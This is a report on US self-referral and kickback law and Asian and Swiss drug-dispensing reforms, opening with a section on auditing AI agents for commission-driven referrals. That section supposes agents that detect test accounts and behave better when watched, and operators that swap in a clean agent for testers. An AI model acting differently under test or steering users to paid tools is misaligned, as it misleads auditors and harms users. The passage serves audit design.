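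Operators could also mislabel their income, as CMS feared doctors would. They might record a commission as a marketing fee or a volume discount. An auditor could check the log against the sellers' records, since a conversion service knows how much it pays each operator and for how many customers.

A complete log would contain users' documents and requests, which creates a privacy problem. Operators could keep the financial entries for every task and ask a small sample of users for permission to store their documents and requests. The auditor could then calculate referral rates from all the tasks and repeat only the sampled ones. Users who agree may have less sensitive documents than those who refuse, so the sample may not be representative.

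### What an outside auditor can't see

A commission test can miss bias that the operator has built into the model. Suppose an operator trains its agent to favour the operator's own conversion service, and the agent refers 32% of tasks whether or not a tester switches off the commission. The excess referral rate is then zero, even though the operator is steering users. The tester could still find that many of the referrals were unnecessary by checking which of the referred tasks the agent can finish unaided.

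Testing the operator's tool under an invented name may also help. If the agent then chooses the tool much less often, it has learned to prefer the brand. The operator may not have intended this, since a model can learn to favor a well-known company from ordinary text. An auditor would need the training records to tell whether the preference was deliberate, and those stay inside the company.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Audits that send scripted patients to doctors work because the doctors rarely identify them. In an Indian study of tuberculosis care that Kwan and colleagues describe, doctors had consented to take part but detected very few of these patients. An AI agent might notice that 1,000 requests follow the same pattern, or that the user's account is new and has no history. The operator could also notice this and give those accounts an agent that does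 not steer users to paid tools.

Medical researchers can measure how much doctors change their behavior when they know they are being tested. They describe a case openly and ask a doctor what to do, then send a scripted patient with the same condition. The difference shows how far the doctor's practice falls short of their knowledge. An auditor could likewise give an agent the same tasks twice, once as an obvious test and once through ordinary-looking accounts with real documents and working payment cards. If the agent referred 5% of the tasks in the obvious test and 30% in the disguised one, a low score on a public benchmark would be weak evidence of how it treats real users.

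Telling operators that they will be tested can also be useful. *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* describes a randomised experiment on whether announcing an undercover audit in advance could improve prescribing in private Chinese clinics. These clinics usually charge no consultation fee and often earn most of their income from selling medicines. An operator that knows testers are coming but can't recognise them has a reason to treat every user as a possible tester. An AI auditor could announce tests in some months and run them secretly in others, to see whether the operator changes the agent when it expects to be tested.

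Finally, the results may depend on who the testers appear to be. The Swiss dentists recommended fewer needless fillings when the patient wore an expensive suit and watch than when he wore cheap clothes, unless he also mentioned that he had asked for advice online. Gottschalk and colleagues describe another experiment in which Greek taxi drivers overcharged or took detours more often when passengers said that their employer would pay. An audit of AI agents would therefore need novice and expert testers, some spending their own money and some with expense accounts. It would also need user accounts with months of history, because by then an agent may have learned what a user doesn't check.

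## What do US laws on self-referral and kickbacks forbid, and have they worked?

Two federal laws forbid US doctors to profit from many of their referrals. The Stark law bars a doctor from referring Medicare patients for certain services to a business in which the doctor has a financial interest. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to give or take payments or other benefits in return for referrals. The government has won settlements worth hundreds of millions of dollars under these laws. There is much less evidence that the laws have reduced unnecessary care, and doctors still use exceptions to refer many patients to their own services.

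To prove that a patient did not need a scan, an investigator has to reconstruct the patient's condition, which is the hardest part of detecting an unnecessary referral. Both laws avoid this step because the government can enforce them by examining the money instead. According to HHS-OIG's *Fraud & Abuse Laws*, a guide for doctors from the US health department's inspector general, a doctor can be guilty of taking a kickback even if the patient needed the service.

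### The Stark law

*The Stark law, from inception to COVID-19 blanket waivers* quotes Congressman Pete Stark complaining in 1989 of "seductive deals promoted by fast buck artists". That year the inspector general reported that Medicare patients received 45% more laboratory services if the doctor who referred them owned a stake in the facility, according to Becker's ASC's *Is Stark law reform finally on the table?*. Congress passed the law named after Stark that December. It first covered only laboratory tests, but Congress extended it in 1993 and 1994. CMS's *Physician Self-Referral* now lists twelve categories of services, including scans, radiotherapy, physical therapy, outpatient drugs and hospital care.

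Suppose a cardiologist's wife owns a tenth of an imaging centre. If the cardiologist sends a Medicare patient there for a CT scan and no exception applies, the referral is illegal and the centre may not bill anyone for the scan. The law imposes strict liability, so this holds even if the patient needed the scan, the price was fair and the cardiologist had forgotten about the shares.

Medicare does not pay for such a scan, and a centre that has already collected the money must repay it. The law, published by the Social Security Administration as *Limitation on Certain Physician Referrals*, also sets a fine of up to $15,000 per service for anyone who knew or should have known that the bill was improper. The maximum is $100,000 for a scheme to get round the ban, such as an agreement between two doctors who each own a laboratory to send their patients to each other's.

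### The Anti-Kickback Statute

The Anti-Kickback Statute dates from 1972. It covers anything a federal health programme pays for, and it applies both to people who offer kickbacks and to people who take them. But it punishes only those who act knowingly and wilfully.

A kickback can be any benefit, including free rent, hotel stays or an inflated consulting fee, even if it is partly a payment for real work. Suppose a laboratory pays a doctor $2,000 a month for advice, and the doctor does give some. Courts still treat the payment as a kickback if at least one of its purposes was to reward referrals, according to the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2026), a lawsuit against a pathology company.

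| | Stark law | Anti-Kickback Statute |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Referring patients to a business with a financial tie to the doctor or a close relative, and billing for the service | Giving or taking anything of value for referrals |
| Services | Twelve listed categories, mainly under Medicare | Anything a federal health programme pays for |
| Intent | Irrelevant to the ban itself | Knowing and wilful |
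| Main penalties | Loss of payment, then civil fines | Up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Protected arrangements | The financial tie must meet an exception | "Safe harbours" guarantee immunity, but an arrangement outside them may still be legal |

HHS-OIG points out that paying for referrals is acceptable in some industries. The $1 that the conversion service pays the operator in the PDF example would be ordinary commerce, but a laboratory that paid a doctor $1 for each Medicare patient referred would be committing a crime. Both laws mainly protect public programmes, so patients who pay for their own care have to rely on state law.

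### How a referral becomes a false claim

The largest penalties come from a third law, the False Claims Act. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false bill to the federal government, and "knowingly" includes recklessly ignoring the truth.

Suppose an imaging centre pays a doctor $50 for each of 100 Medicare patients, and Medicare pays the centre $400 a scan. Under a 2010 amendment, any bill for a service that results from a kickback counts as a false claim. The centre owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each bill. The Justice Department gives the current range as $14,308 to $28,619. If the whole payment counts as a loss, the centre owes at least

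3 × (100 × $400) + 100 × $14,308 = $120,000 + $1,430,800 = $1,550,800

which is nearly 39 times what Medicare paid. A bill that violates the Stark law can become a false claim too, if the business knew of the violation or recklessly ignored it.

Penalties need to be large because the government checks few bills. Medicare receives about a billion claims a year and generally pays them without looking at medical records. In the example, the centre faces at least $15,508 in damages and penalties for each scan. Even if the whole $400 were profit, the centre would lose money on average once its risk of having to pay exceeded about 2.6% ($400 / $15,508).

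Whistleblowers raise that risk. A private person can sue on the government's behalf, and the government can take over the case. If the suit succeeds, the whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of the money, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The finance director who approves a doctor's contract knows what the doctor earns from a referral, which patients rarely know.

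### The exceptions

Congress wrote exceptions into the Stark law because a complete ban would also have stopped useful arrangements. The exception for in-office ancillary services is the most important for tests and scans. Without it, a doctor who owned a practice could not bill Medicare for testing a patient's blood in the office.

To meet the conditions, the doctor, a colleague in the same practice or someone they supervise must perform the service, and the doctor or the practice must bill for it. The service can take place in the building where the practice sees patients. A group practice can also use a separate building where it centralises these services, so a scanner across town can count as "in-office".

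None of these conditions requires the patient to have the service on the day of the visit, although defenders of the exception emphasise that convenience. The exception even covers radiotherapy, which usually takes many visits. Most of the growth described earlier in doctors' own imaging and radiotherapy took place under this exception. Members of Congress and the administration have proposed ending it, but the American Medical Association (2015) points out that GAO did not propose this in any of its reports.

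Other exceptions allow doctors to invest. *Physician Self-Referral Arrangements* (1993) describes supporters' argument that physician ownership stimulates competition and provides services that communities need. A small town might have no scanner unless local doctors bought one, so the law lets doctors own businesses that serve almost entirely rural patients. But those patients also have the fewest alternatives if their doctor recommends a scan they don't need.

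Doctors could also own part of a hospital where they worked, if their stake was in the whole hospital and not in one department. In a large general hospital, such a stake gives a doctor little reason to refer more patients, since a surgeon who owns 0.1% gets $1 of every $1,000 in profit. But in a small hospital that offers only surgery and has ten equal owners, each surgeon gets $100. In 2003, Congress suspended the exception for new specialty hospitals for 18 months. The Affordable Care Act then barred new physician-owned hospitals from opening after 2010, according to Becker's ASC, and restricted the growth of existing ones.

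Leases and jobs are harder to regulate because hospitals have good reasons to rent equipment from doctors and to employ them. Suppose a doctor rents a scanner to a hospital. A fixed rent of $10,000 a month gives the doctor no reason to refer an extra patient, but a rent of $100 a scan works like a commission. Since October 2009, CMS has banned per-scan rents when the scanner's owner referred the patient. Similarly, a hospital may pay an employed surgeon a bonus for operations the surgeon performs, but not for scans the surgeon orders from colleagues.

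In 2020, CMS added three exceptions for "value-based arrangements", in which doctors and hospitals work together to improve care or control its cost. One exception is for participants who take on full financial risk for the cost of patients' care, another is for those who take on a meaningful share of it, and the third is for those who take on none. The conditions are stricter when participants take on less risk.

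The reasoning is that a practice paid a fixed sum for all of a patient's care loses money on an extra scan. Because this can lead doctors to withhold care, an older exception for incentive plans forbids paying doctors to limit a particular patient's necessary care. The new exception that requires no financial risk lacks the restraint that a fixed sum puts on ordering, so it depends more on its other conditions.

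### Tuomey: contracts to keep surgery in the hospital

Tuomey Healthcare System, a hospital group in Sumter, South Carolina, feared losing its outpatient procedures to a new surgery centre. According to the Justice Department's *United States Resolves $237 Million False Claims Act Judgment*, Tuomey signed contracts with 19 specialists that required them to send it those procedures. The government argued that in return Tuomey paid them far more than their work was worth, including part of what Medicare paid for the procedures. One of Tuomey's lawyers had warned that the contracts were risky.

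Michael Drakeford, an orthopaedic surgeon, refused to sign and sued in 2005. In 2013 a jury found that the contracts violated the Stark law and counted 21,730 false claims worth $39.3 million, according to Bricker Graydon's *$237 million judgment against Tuomey Healthcare upheld by federal appeals court*. The $237.4 million judgment was three times that sum ($117.9 million) plus a penalty of about $5,500 for each claim. At today's minimum penalty per claim, the judgment would be about $429 million.

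Tuomey could not pay, so in October 2015 it settled for $72.4 million and agreed to be sold to a larger hospital group. Drakeford received $18.1 million, a quarter of the settlement. The former chief executive later paid $1 million and accepted a four-year exclusion from federal health programmes, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Executive of South Carolina Hospital Pays $1 Million*.

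The Tuomey case was mainly about diverted referrals. Tuomey wanted patients to have their procedures at its hospital instead of the rival centre, and the government did not have to show that anyone had needless surgery. Maida's *Ten Years Later* recounts that the case still took ten years, two jury trials and two appeals. The judgment was six times what Medicare had paid for the procedures, though patients may have needed many of them.

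### Community Health Network: salaries as payment for referrals

Community Health Network, a hospital group in Indianapolis, employed its doctors instead of signing outside contracts. The government alleged that from 2008 the group recruited hundreds of doctors to capture their referrals, sometimes paying them double what they had earned in private practice. According to the Justice Department's *Community Health Network Agrees to Pay $345 Million*, the group also paid bonuses to doctors who reached a target for referrals within its network.

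A hospital can defend a high salary by showing that it matches the market rate. Community hired a valuation firm for this purpose, but the government alleged that Community gave the firm false figures and then ignored its warnings. Thomas Fischer, Community's former chief financial officer and chief operating officer, sued in 2014.

Community settled for $345 million in December 2023, without a finding that it had broken the law. According to *The Stark law debate in 10 numbers* (Becker's ASC), it paid another $135 million in January 2025 to resolve the rest of Fischer's case, which the article calls the largest Stark enforcement action in the department's history.

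Settlements like this are much smaller than the penalties the law allows. Compliance Week's *Community Health Network to pay $345M in historic Stark Law case* reports that $167 million of the first settlement was restitution, so Community paid about 2.07 times that sum. If every offender expected to pay 2.07 times its improper revenue, and that revenue were all profit, the offence would be unprofitable only if the chance of paying exceeded 48%. With a 20% profit margin, the threshold would be about 10%. Both are far above the 2.6% in the imaging example, although a provider also has to consider legal fees, years of monitoring and damage to its reputation.

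### Advanced Pathology Solutions: a laboratory in the doctor's office

The third case, from 2026, involved both diverted referrals and unnecessary tests. After a doctor takes a tissue sample from a patient's gut, a technician stains a thin slice and a pathologist examines it. Medicare pays separately for preparing the slide and for interpreting it.

Advanced Pathology Solutions (APS), an Arkansas laboratory, helped about 50 gastroenterology practices set up small laboratories in their offices. The practices billed for preparing the slides and agreed to send all of them to APS, which billed for interpreting them. The government alleged that APS gave the practices cheap or free services in return for this business. APS typically charged a practice $10,000 to set up the laboratory and $1,000 a month for a medical director. When one practice considered leaving, an APS manager estimated that the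 practice would lose benefits worth more than $86,000 a year.

APS allegedly told technicians to add special stains automatically, based on which part of the gut the sample came from, before any pathologist had examined the routine slide. That slide is usually enough for a diagnosis. Each added stain let both the practice and APS bill more.

If the allegations are right, the law affected APS's paperwork more than the way it did business. In emails quoted in the complaint, one representative told a customer that APS had to charge for setting up the laboratory, or the arrangement could look like a Stark violation. But the chief executive wrote, "I really could care less about the $10,000 fee," and had an employee bill one practice for half of it while leaving the full amount in the contract.

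In June 2026, APS and three current and former owners agreed to pay $30 million to settle allegations (Justice Department, *Arkansas Pathology Laboratory and Its Owners Pay $30M to Settle Allegations*). One of its customers, Atlanta Gastroenterology Associates, had settled for $4.75 million in February (Justice Department, *Gastroenterology Practice Agrees to Pay $4.75M to Settle Allegations of Kickbacks*). Neither settlement included a finding of liability. The whistleblowers included a former part-owner of APS and two of its former sales staff.

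The APS settlement also covered an ordinary-looking commission. The government alleged that APS paid a man 4% of what it collected for a nerve test he encouraged doctors to order. OpenAI reportedly charged merchants the same percentage on Instant Checkout sales.

### How much money the government recovers

False Claims Act settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the highest annual total so far. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits, up from 980 the year before.

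These totals overstate how much the government has collected for kickbacks and self-referral. They cover every kind of fraud against the government, and The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that they include judgments still under appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. Kickback cases are still common. In early December 2026, the US subsidiary of a German medical device company agreed to pay $53 million over alleged kickbacks (Appel, 2026, *Medical device company pays $53M to settle kickback allegations brought by whistleblowers*).

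Hospitals and doctors report many Stark violations themselves. CMS settled 244 of these disclosures in 2025 for $20.4 million, an average of about $84,000, according to CMS's *Self-Referral Disclosure Protocol Settlements*. From 2011 to 2025 it settled 1,234 for $105 million, less than a third of Community's first payment. The smallest settlement was $2 and the largest about $2.7 million.

CMS settlements rose from 27 in 2021 to 314 in 2024. Violations may not have risen, because CMS had a backlog of old disclosures to settle (McGuireWoods, *CMS Again Settles Record Stark Self-Disclosures in 2023*, 2024).

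### Have the laws reduced unnecessary care?

Recoveries are a poor measure of success. They can rise because more companies break the law or because the government catches more of them, and a law that everyone obeyed would produce no recoveries. To measure deterrence, researchers need to compare the amount of care doctors provided with the amount they would have provided without the law.

The Stark law is difficult to study in this way because it took effect across the country at once. Researchers could compare Medicare patients with privately insured patients, whom the law does not cover. But a doctor who sold an imaging centre to comply would lose the incentive to order scans for both groups, so the difference between them would change little even if the law had worked.

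State laws offer a better comparison. Maryland, for instance, bars orthopaedic surgeons from referring patients for MRI scans on their own practice's machine, although federal law allows such referrals. Researchers could compare scan rates there with rates in neighbouring states before and after a change in the law or its enforcement. They would have to count patients by home state, because some would cross the border for a scan.

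GAO found that two decades after Congress passed the Stark law, doctors who began to refer patients to their own scanners made many more MRI referrals. The law's in-office exception allowed this, so the increase shows that the law left a strong incentive in place. The finding is weaker evidence of the law's overall effect, because it does not show how many more scans doctors would have ordered if they had also been free to invest in outside imaging centres.

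The American Medical Association, whose doctor members benefit from the exception, disputes that it does much harm. It commissioned the actuarial firm Milliman to examine Medicare claims. The association's *Medicare in-office ancillary services exception* reports that the firm found no significant increase in use or costs, and that limiting self-referral might raise costs. Overall trends could hide an effect, since use can rise among self-referring doctors while falling elsewhere.

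The ban on new physician-owned hospitals removed one way for physicians to invest. Its effect on patients depends on what surgeons did instead. Some could buy a stake in an outpatient surgery centre, which a safe harbour in the kickback law can protect. Urologists who own such stakes tend to operate more often than other urologists. If surgeons moved their money and patients from hospitals to surgery centres, the ban would have reduced self-referral to hospitals without reducing needless operations.

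Whistleblower suits might deter overuse more than the Stark law's ban does, because one large settlement can alarm other companies with similar contracts. Researchers can test this by tracking Medicare bills for a service before and after a suit over it becomes public, including bills from companies that weren't sued. They also need to check patients' health, because a hospital afraid of a lawsuit may stop some necessary procedures along with unnecessary ones, and the bills alone wouldn't show the difference.

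### Cutting the price instead

Medicare can also reduce the profit from self-referral by paying less for the service. Suppose it pays $400 for a scan that costs $300 to perform. Cutting the payment by 10% reduces the profit from $100 to $60, and cutting it by 30% turns the profit into a $20 loss. Unlike a ban, a price cut needs no investigation of who owns the scanner, and Medicare saves money even if doctors order just as many scans.

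But a price cut also lowers payments to independent centres that have no influence over referrals. If Medicare cuts the price too far, patients may struggle to get scans they need. In Clemens and Gottlieb's study, lower fees led to less care, but doctors can also respond by performing more procedures, as the thoracic surgeons did, or by moving tests to more expensive hospitals, as happened with nuclear heart tests.

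Two larger cuts did not end the incentive either. A 2005 law capped what Medicare pays for performing many scans in doctors' offices at the rate it pays hospital outpatient departments. The cap took effect in 2007, yet the doctors GAO followed from 2008 still increased their MRI referrals sharply when they began to self-refer. In 2013, CMS cut the payment for a common pathology service, routine tissue examination, by roughly 30%. In 2015, APS began promoting its office laboratories and allegedly told one large practice it could make more than $3 million a year from them.

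These examples suggest that a price cut is unreliable protection when nobody knows the seller's costs. If a test costs much less to perform than Medicare assumes, even a 30% cut leaves a profit. The cuts may still have slowed the growth in referrals.

Changing both how and how much Medicare pays would address the incentive more directly. Ohsfeldt and colleagues note in *In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume* that some critics would rather replace payment for each service than end the in-office exception. A fixed payment per patient removes the profit from an extra scan, but it could lead doctors to provide too little care.

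### The cost of a strict rule

The law firm McGuireWoods describes the Stark law as highly technical and says violations are often inadvertent. For example, a lease between a hospital and a doctor must be written and signed, last at least a year and set a fair rent in advance. If the rent is fair but the parties never put the lease in writing, the hospital may have to repay Medicare for every patient that doctor referred for a listed service. The repayment depends on the value of the referrals, so it can be far larger than the rent.

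Some recent settlements involve payments that look modest compared with the Tuomey contracts. Trinity, which operates a hospital in Ohio, paid $1.7 million in 2026 over office leases with two doctors, according to the Justice Department's *Trinity Hospital Agrees to Pay $1.7M to Resolve Alleged Stark Law Violations*. *Arizona Surgical Hospital Agrees to Pay $5.6M*, also from the Justice Department, describes a case over interest that a hospital paid on bonds held by a group of referring doctors. Both cases came to light through voluntary disclosure, and the government does not allege in either announcement that any patient received unnecessary care.

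But these cases involved more than missing signatures. The government alleged that Trinity's leases exceeded fair market value, and a generous lease is an easy way to reward a doctor for referrals. The Arizona case involved alleged kickbacks as well as Stark violations. The disclosure that CMS settled for $2 is a stronger example of a technical fault, although one can't tell from the amount alone what went wrong.

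A rule that depended on intent would spare honest hospitals, but it would be much harder to enforce. Doctors can sincerely believe their patients need the scans they profit from, and few companies leave emails as candid as those in the APS complaint. Strict liability lets the government recover Medicare's money without proving what anyone believed. The False Claims Act's higher penalties still require knowledge or recklessness, so a hospital that makes an honest mistake should have to repay Medicare but not pay triple damages.

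CMS has also relaxed some paperwork requirements. It now accepts a collection of documents as evidence of a written agreement, and has made it easier to correct a missing signature. Since 2010, it has been able to reduce what a hospital owes for a Stark violation, which gives hospitals a reason to report their mistakes. None of these changes allows a hospital to pay a doctor for referrals.

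## Does separating the adviser from the seller work?

When governments have stopped doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe, doctors have prescribed less, but only where they actually lost the profit. Total spending often has not fallen. Governments raised other fees to win doctors' consent, and some hospitals sold more of something else.

Structural separation bars advisers from selling, or profiting from, what they recommend. US law does not fully require this, since it lets doctors supply many services within their own practices. Several Asian governments have gone further with drugs, which doctors there traditionally both prescribed and sold.

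### Taiwan's city-by-city reform

Taiwan's national insurer paid doctors for the drugs they dispensed, and by unofficial estimates, half of that payment was profit. In March 1997 the government barred doctors in Taipei and Kaohsiung from dispensing drugs at most visits, so patients would have to take a prescription to a pharmacy. A year later it extended the rule to Taichung and Chiayi. Hsinchu and Tainan kept the old system, so researchers could use them for comparison.

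A team from Taiwan and Harvard analysed 55 million insurance claims from clinics and pharmacies in the six cities. One member ran the national insurer, and Taiwan's health department supported the research, so the team was not fully independent. The table covers clinics that had no pharmacist of their own after the reform and gives spending in US dollars. It compares the three months before each reform with three months after it.

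| Cities | Visits with a prescription | Drug spending per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Taipei and Kaohsiung | 95.3% → 79.1% | $3.21 → $2.88 |
| Comparison cities, same months | 97.3% → 96.2% | $3.19 → $3.24 |
| Taichung and Chiayi | 96.2% → 67.4% | $3.44 → $2.29 |
| Comparison cities, same months | 97.4% → 96.3% | $3.31 → $3.36 |

Relative to the comparison cities, prescribing fell by 15 percentage points in the first pair of cities and 28 in the second. Drug spending per visit fell by 12% in the first pair and almost 36% in the second. The team's summary reports a fall in prescribing of 17% to 34%, somewhat more than these figures imply. Most of the saving came from patients who left without any drugs.

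The claims usually didn't record which drugs a patient received, so the team could not check whether doctors had stopped prescribing useless drugs or useful ones. The effect may also have faded, since the saving in Taipei and Kaohsiung was 38 cents a visit when measured over three months but 29 cents over nine. The team wondered whether doctors had begun sending patients to particular pharmacies in return for payment, but had no direct evidence.

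### Sellers that still belong to the doctor

After Taiwanese doctors protested against the reform, the government let clinics keep selling drugs if they hired their own pharmacists. The clinics paid the pharmacists a salary and kept the profit.

Almost no clinic had a pharmacist before the reform. Afterwards, 64% of clinics in the four cities had one, including nearly all the busiest clinics. If a pharmacist costs $1,000 a month (an invented figure) and the clinic makes $1.60 on the drugs from each visit, it needs 625 visits a month to cover the salary. In Taipei and Kaohsiung, 10% of clinics with fewer than 400 monthly visits hired a pharmacist, compared with 95% of those with at least 2,000.

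At clinics with a pharmacist, drug spending per visit changed by nearly the same amount as in the comparison cities. The difference was at most 5 cents, which could easily be chance. These clinics saw most of the patients, so the reform barely affected prescribing in the four cities as a whole. An AI operator that moved its paid tools into a sister company and kept the profit would be in much the same position as these clinics.

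Clinics chose whether to hire a pharmacist, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The team therefore repeated the analysis for clinics with more than 800 visits a month. Among those without a pharmacist, the reductions were about the same as in the first analysis in Taichung and Chiayi, and half as large in Taipei and Kaohsiung. The team estimated that closing the loophole would save 3.5% to 12% of outpatient drug spending, assuming clinics with pharmacists would respond as those without them had.

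Japan's government tried to separate prescribing from dispensing after the Second World War, but the doctors' association resisted, and doctors still dispensed 80% of drugs in 1995. Even when a patient took a prescription elsewhere, according to *Experts' Agency Problems* (Iizuka, 2001), the pharmacy was often directly in front of the clinic and connected to the doctor through ownership or rebates. Japan outlawed such explicit financial ties in 1996, but they seem to have continued for some time.

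### Why Taiwan's total spending did not clearly fall

At clinics without a pharmacist, drug spending fell, but the total cost of a visit did not clearly fall. The next table breaks down the change in cost, again after subtracting the change in the comparison cities.

| Part of the bill | Taipei and Kaohsiung | Taichung and Chiayi |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | −$0.38 | −$1.21 |
| Consultation fee | +$0.28 | +$0.35 |
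| Dispensing fee | +$0.11 | +$0.07 |
| Tests and treatment | +$0.53 | +$0.07 |
| Total | +$0.55 | −$0.72 |

The government raised consultation fees to compensate doctors and dispensing fees to persuade pharmacies to take on dispensing. In Taipei and Kaohsiung, these increases added 39 cents to the cost of a visit, which cancelled out the 38 cents saved on drugs. In Taichung and Chiayi, they offset about a third of the saving.

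Doctors control only the spending on tests and treatment. The 53-cent increase in that spending in Taipei and Kaohsiung looks like an attempt to replace lost income, but its 95% interval runs from a fall of about $1.06 to a rise of about $2.12. The team found no evidence that doctors made up their losses this way or that visits increased. But the interval is so wide that doctors could have added several times as much in tests as patients saved on drugs.

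The total for Taichung and Chiayi is just as uncertain. The reform may well have saved money there, since the estimated fall of 72 cents is about 6% of the cost of a visit.

### South Korea's stricter rule

South Korea's reform avoided the loophole in Taiwan's. From July 2000, doctors could not dispense drugs to most outpatients, hospitals had to close their outpatient dispensaries, and pharmacists could no longer prescribe. The government had first discussed separating prescribing from dispensing in 1963 and postponed it several times.

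Doctors went on strike repeatedly. To keep clinics open, the government raised outpatient consultation fees by 72% and prescribing fees fivefold in 2000 (Kim and Ruger 2008, *Pharmaceutical Reform In South Korea And The Lessons It Provides*). The average clinic's annual income rose from 299 million won in 1998 to 338 million in 2001, so clinics as a group more than recovered what they lost on drugs.

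Doctors prescribed slightly fewer drugs after the reform, but more expensive ones. The average number per case fell from 6.09 in 1999 to 5.80 in 2001, while the cost of drugs per episode of illness rose by 12%. At clinics, high-priced drugs rose from 26% to 34% of outpatient prescriptions in a year. Kim and Ruger point out that doctors had no financial reason to choose cheaper drugs, and that foreign drug companies were giving them sizeable non-cash benefits, so a doctor who couldn't sell a drug could still be rewarded for prescribing it.

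Hospitals also found other income. Services that insurance did not cover and whose fees the government did not regulate provided 19% of general hospitals' profits before the reform and 26% afterwards.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to separation, because the reform applied almost everywhere at once. The government had also changed drug payments in 1999 so that insurance repaid hospitals only what they had spent on a drug. In principle, that removed the profit on drugs months before doctors had to stop selling them, although secret discounts continued.

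Even the effect on antibiotics, a main reason for the reform, is disputed. Hospitals prescribed them to 43% of patients in late 2001, down from 49% a year earlier. But another government agency reported that antibiotic production and imports kept rising.

The insurer's drug spending doubled between 2001 and 2006. Kwon, Yang and Godman (2015), in *Key components of increased drug expenditure in South Korea*, then split the growth from 2006 to 2010 into three parts:

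0.86 × 1.26 × 1.32 ≈ 1.43

Total drug spending rose by 43%. Prices of existing drugs fell by 14%, but patients used 26% more drugs, and a shift towards more expensive drugs added another 32%. New drugs accounted for only 17% of the increase. Separation did not control spending by itself, but the growth does not prove that it failed, because an ageing population needs more medicine and nobody knows what doctors would have prescribed if they had still been selling drugs.

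### Removing the profit but not the seller

A government can also let doctors or hospitals keep selling drugs but take away the profit. Japan has tried to reduce it gradually. From 1992 the government reset each drug's retail price every two years with this formula:

new retail price = last wholesale price + R × last retail price

Suppose a doctor buys a drug for 75 yen and sells it for 100. With R at 10%, its 1997 level, the new retail price is 75 yen plus 10% of the old price, or 85 yen, and the doctor's margin falls from 25 yen to 10. But the manufacturer can restore the margin by cutting its wholesale price to 60 yen, and has reason to if doctors favour profitable drugs. In 1996, four years after the formula took effect, doctors still made an average of $43,000 each from drug margins.

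Iizuka studied drugs for high blood pressure and found that doctors favoured those with larger margins. Doctors also cared about what patients paid, but the average doctor would accept an extra cost of 79 cents to a patient too young to qualify for cheaper care in order to earn another dollar. In a model that holds prices constant, eliminating the margin would reduce demand for these drugs by up to 14% and spending by up to 21%, though manufacturers might respond by changing their prices. The published version, Iizuka (2007), *Experts' agency problems*, also concludes that margins influence doctors' choices.

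Iizuka (2012), in *Physician Agency and Adoption of Generic Pharmaceuticals*, found that Japanese doctors choosing between a brand-name drug and its cheaper generic responded to the difference in profit between the two and often gave too little weight to the patient's costs. According to GaBI Online's *Prescribing and dispensing generics in Japan* (2015), daily drug costs were lower in districts where prescribing and dispensing were more separate, though those districts may have differed in other ways.

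From 2009, China gradually eliminated the 15% markup that public hospitals had been allowed to add to the wholesale price of drugs. Hospitals still sold the drugs and still earned money from tests, beds and nursing.

*Physician-Induced Demand: Evidence from China's Drug Price Zero-Markup Policy* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence of substitution. It compares township health centres, which lost the drug mark-up in October 2010, with county hospitals, which still had it. Relative to the county hospitals, the centres' drug spending per admission fell by 47% and spending on other services rose by 32%. Total spending per admission fell by roughly a tenth, which could be due to chance.

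Part of the saving on drugs came from lower prices. Among drugs that both types of facility used before and after the change, price and quantity each fell by about 16%. Prices for other services did not change, so the 32% increase came from supplying more of them, unlike the higher consultation fees in Taiwan. The centres added most to tests, bed stays and nursing, where doctors have a lot of discretion, and little to medical materials, where they have less.

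Tests and other services may have been profitable all along, but Fang and colleagues suggest that the centres held back from selling more of them because they take up a doctor's time, whereas writing a prescription takes very little. Once the centres earned nothing from drugs, the extra work became worthwhile.

Admissions per doctor at the township centres fell by 30% relative to the county hospitals, so total spending probably fell by more than spending per admission did. Fang and colleagues read this as evidence that doctors had been treating some patients only because it was profitable. But patients may also have moved to the county hospitals, which would make the fall look larger than it was. Readmission rates, a rough measure of quality, hardly changed.

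Shanghai's hospitals show a similar pattern. The city phased out the mark-up on drugs between 2015 and 2017, and *Differential effect of China's Zero Markup Drug Policy on provider-induced demand* (Zhang, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) followed 150 hospitals until 2019. At the smaller ones, drug spending per inpatient fell by 36%, while spending on tests rose by 25% and on medical services by 27%. The total stayed within 4% of its starting level. The study had no comparison group, and China's reforms also raised the prices of some services, so part of the increase may reflect higher fees rather than extra care.

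### When doctors gain the right to sell

The Swiss canton of Zurich provides the opposite experiment, because it let more doctors sell the drugs they prescribe. The cities of Zurich and Winterthur had banned doctors from dispensing drugs since 1951, while the rest of the canton allowed it. Doctors in the two cities gained the right in May 2012, after a cantonal vote.

Annual drug costs rose by 20 to 30 francs per patient, or 4% to 5%, according to the CSS Institute's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), which summarises research by Müller, Schmid and Gerfin. Doctors chose more profitable brands and replaced large packages with smaller ones, but they did not medicate more patients or give them larger doses. The full paper, *Rents for pills*, reports no harm to patients' health. Costs did not clearly rise for patients in managed-care plans, such as those that require them to see a family doctor first.

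*Financial incentives and physician prescription behavior* (Burkhard, Schmid and Wüthrich, 2018), a comparison across German-speaking Switzerland, found a far larger effect, with dispensing raising drug costs per patient by 52% among general practitioners and 56% among specialists. The mechanism also differed, as dispensing general practitioners supplied 56% more days of medicine per patient, at a slightly lower price per day.

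Burkhard and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of doctors, patients and local health care, but regions that have allowed dispensing for decades may differ from other regions in ways the data do not capture. Other comparisons between cantons have found lower drug spending where more doctors dispense. The Zurich estimate is more convincing because it compares the same places before and after a change in the law. But it may understate the long-run effect, since doctors who had spent their careers under a ban may take years to change their habits.

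Only some general practices in England dispense drugs. *Physician Dispensing and Drug Expenditures* uses prescriptions from 2012 to 2017 to estimate that dispensing adds £15.68 a year to spending per patient, mostly because doctors prescribe more items.

### Making a separation hold

Taiwan's rule should have depended on who profited from the drugs instead of who dispensed them. A stronger rule would treat any pharmacy that a doctor owns, employs or takes rebates from as part of the doctor's business. It would also cover gifts from manufacturers, which can reward a doctor for prescribing a drug that someone else sells.

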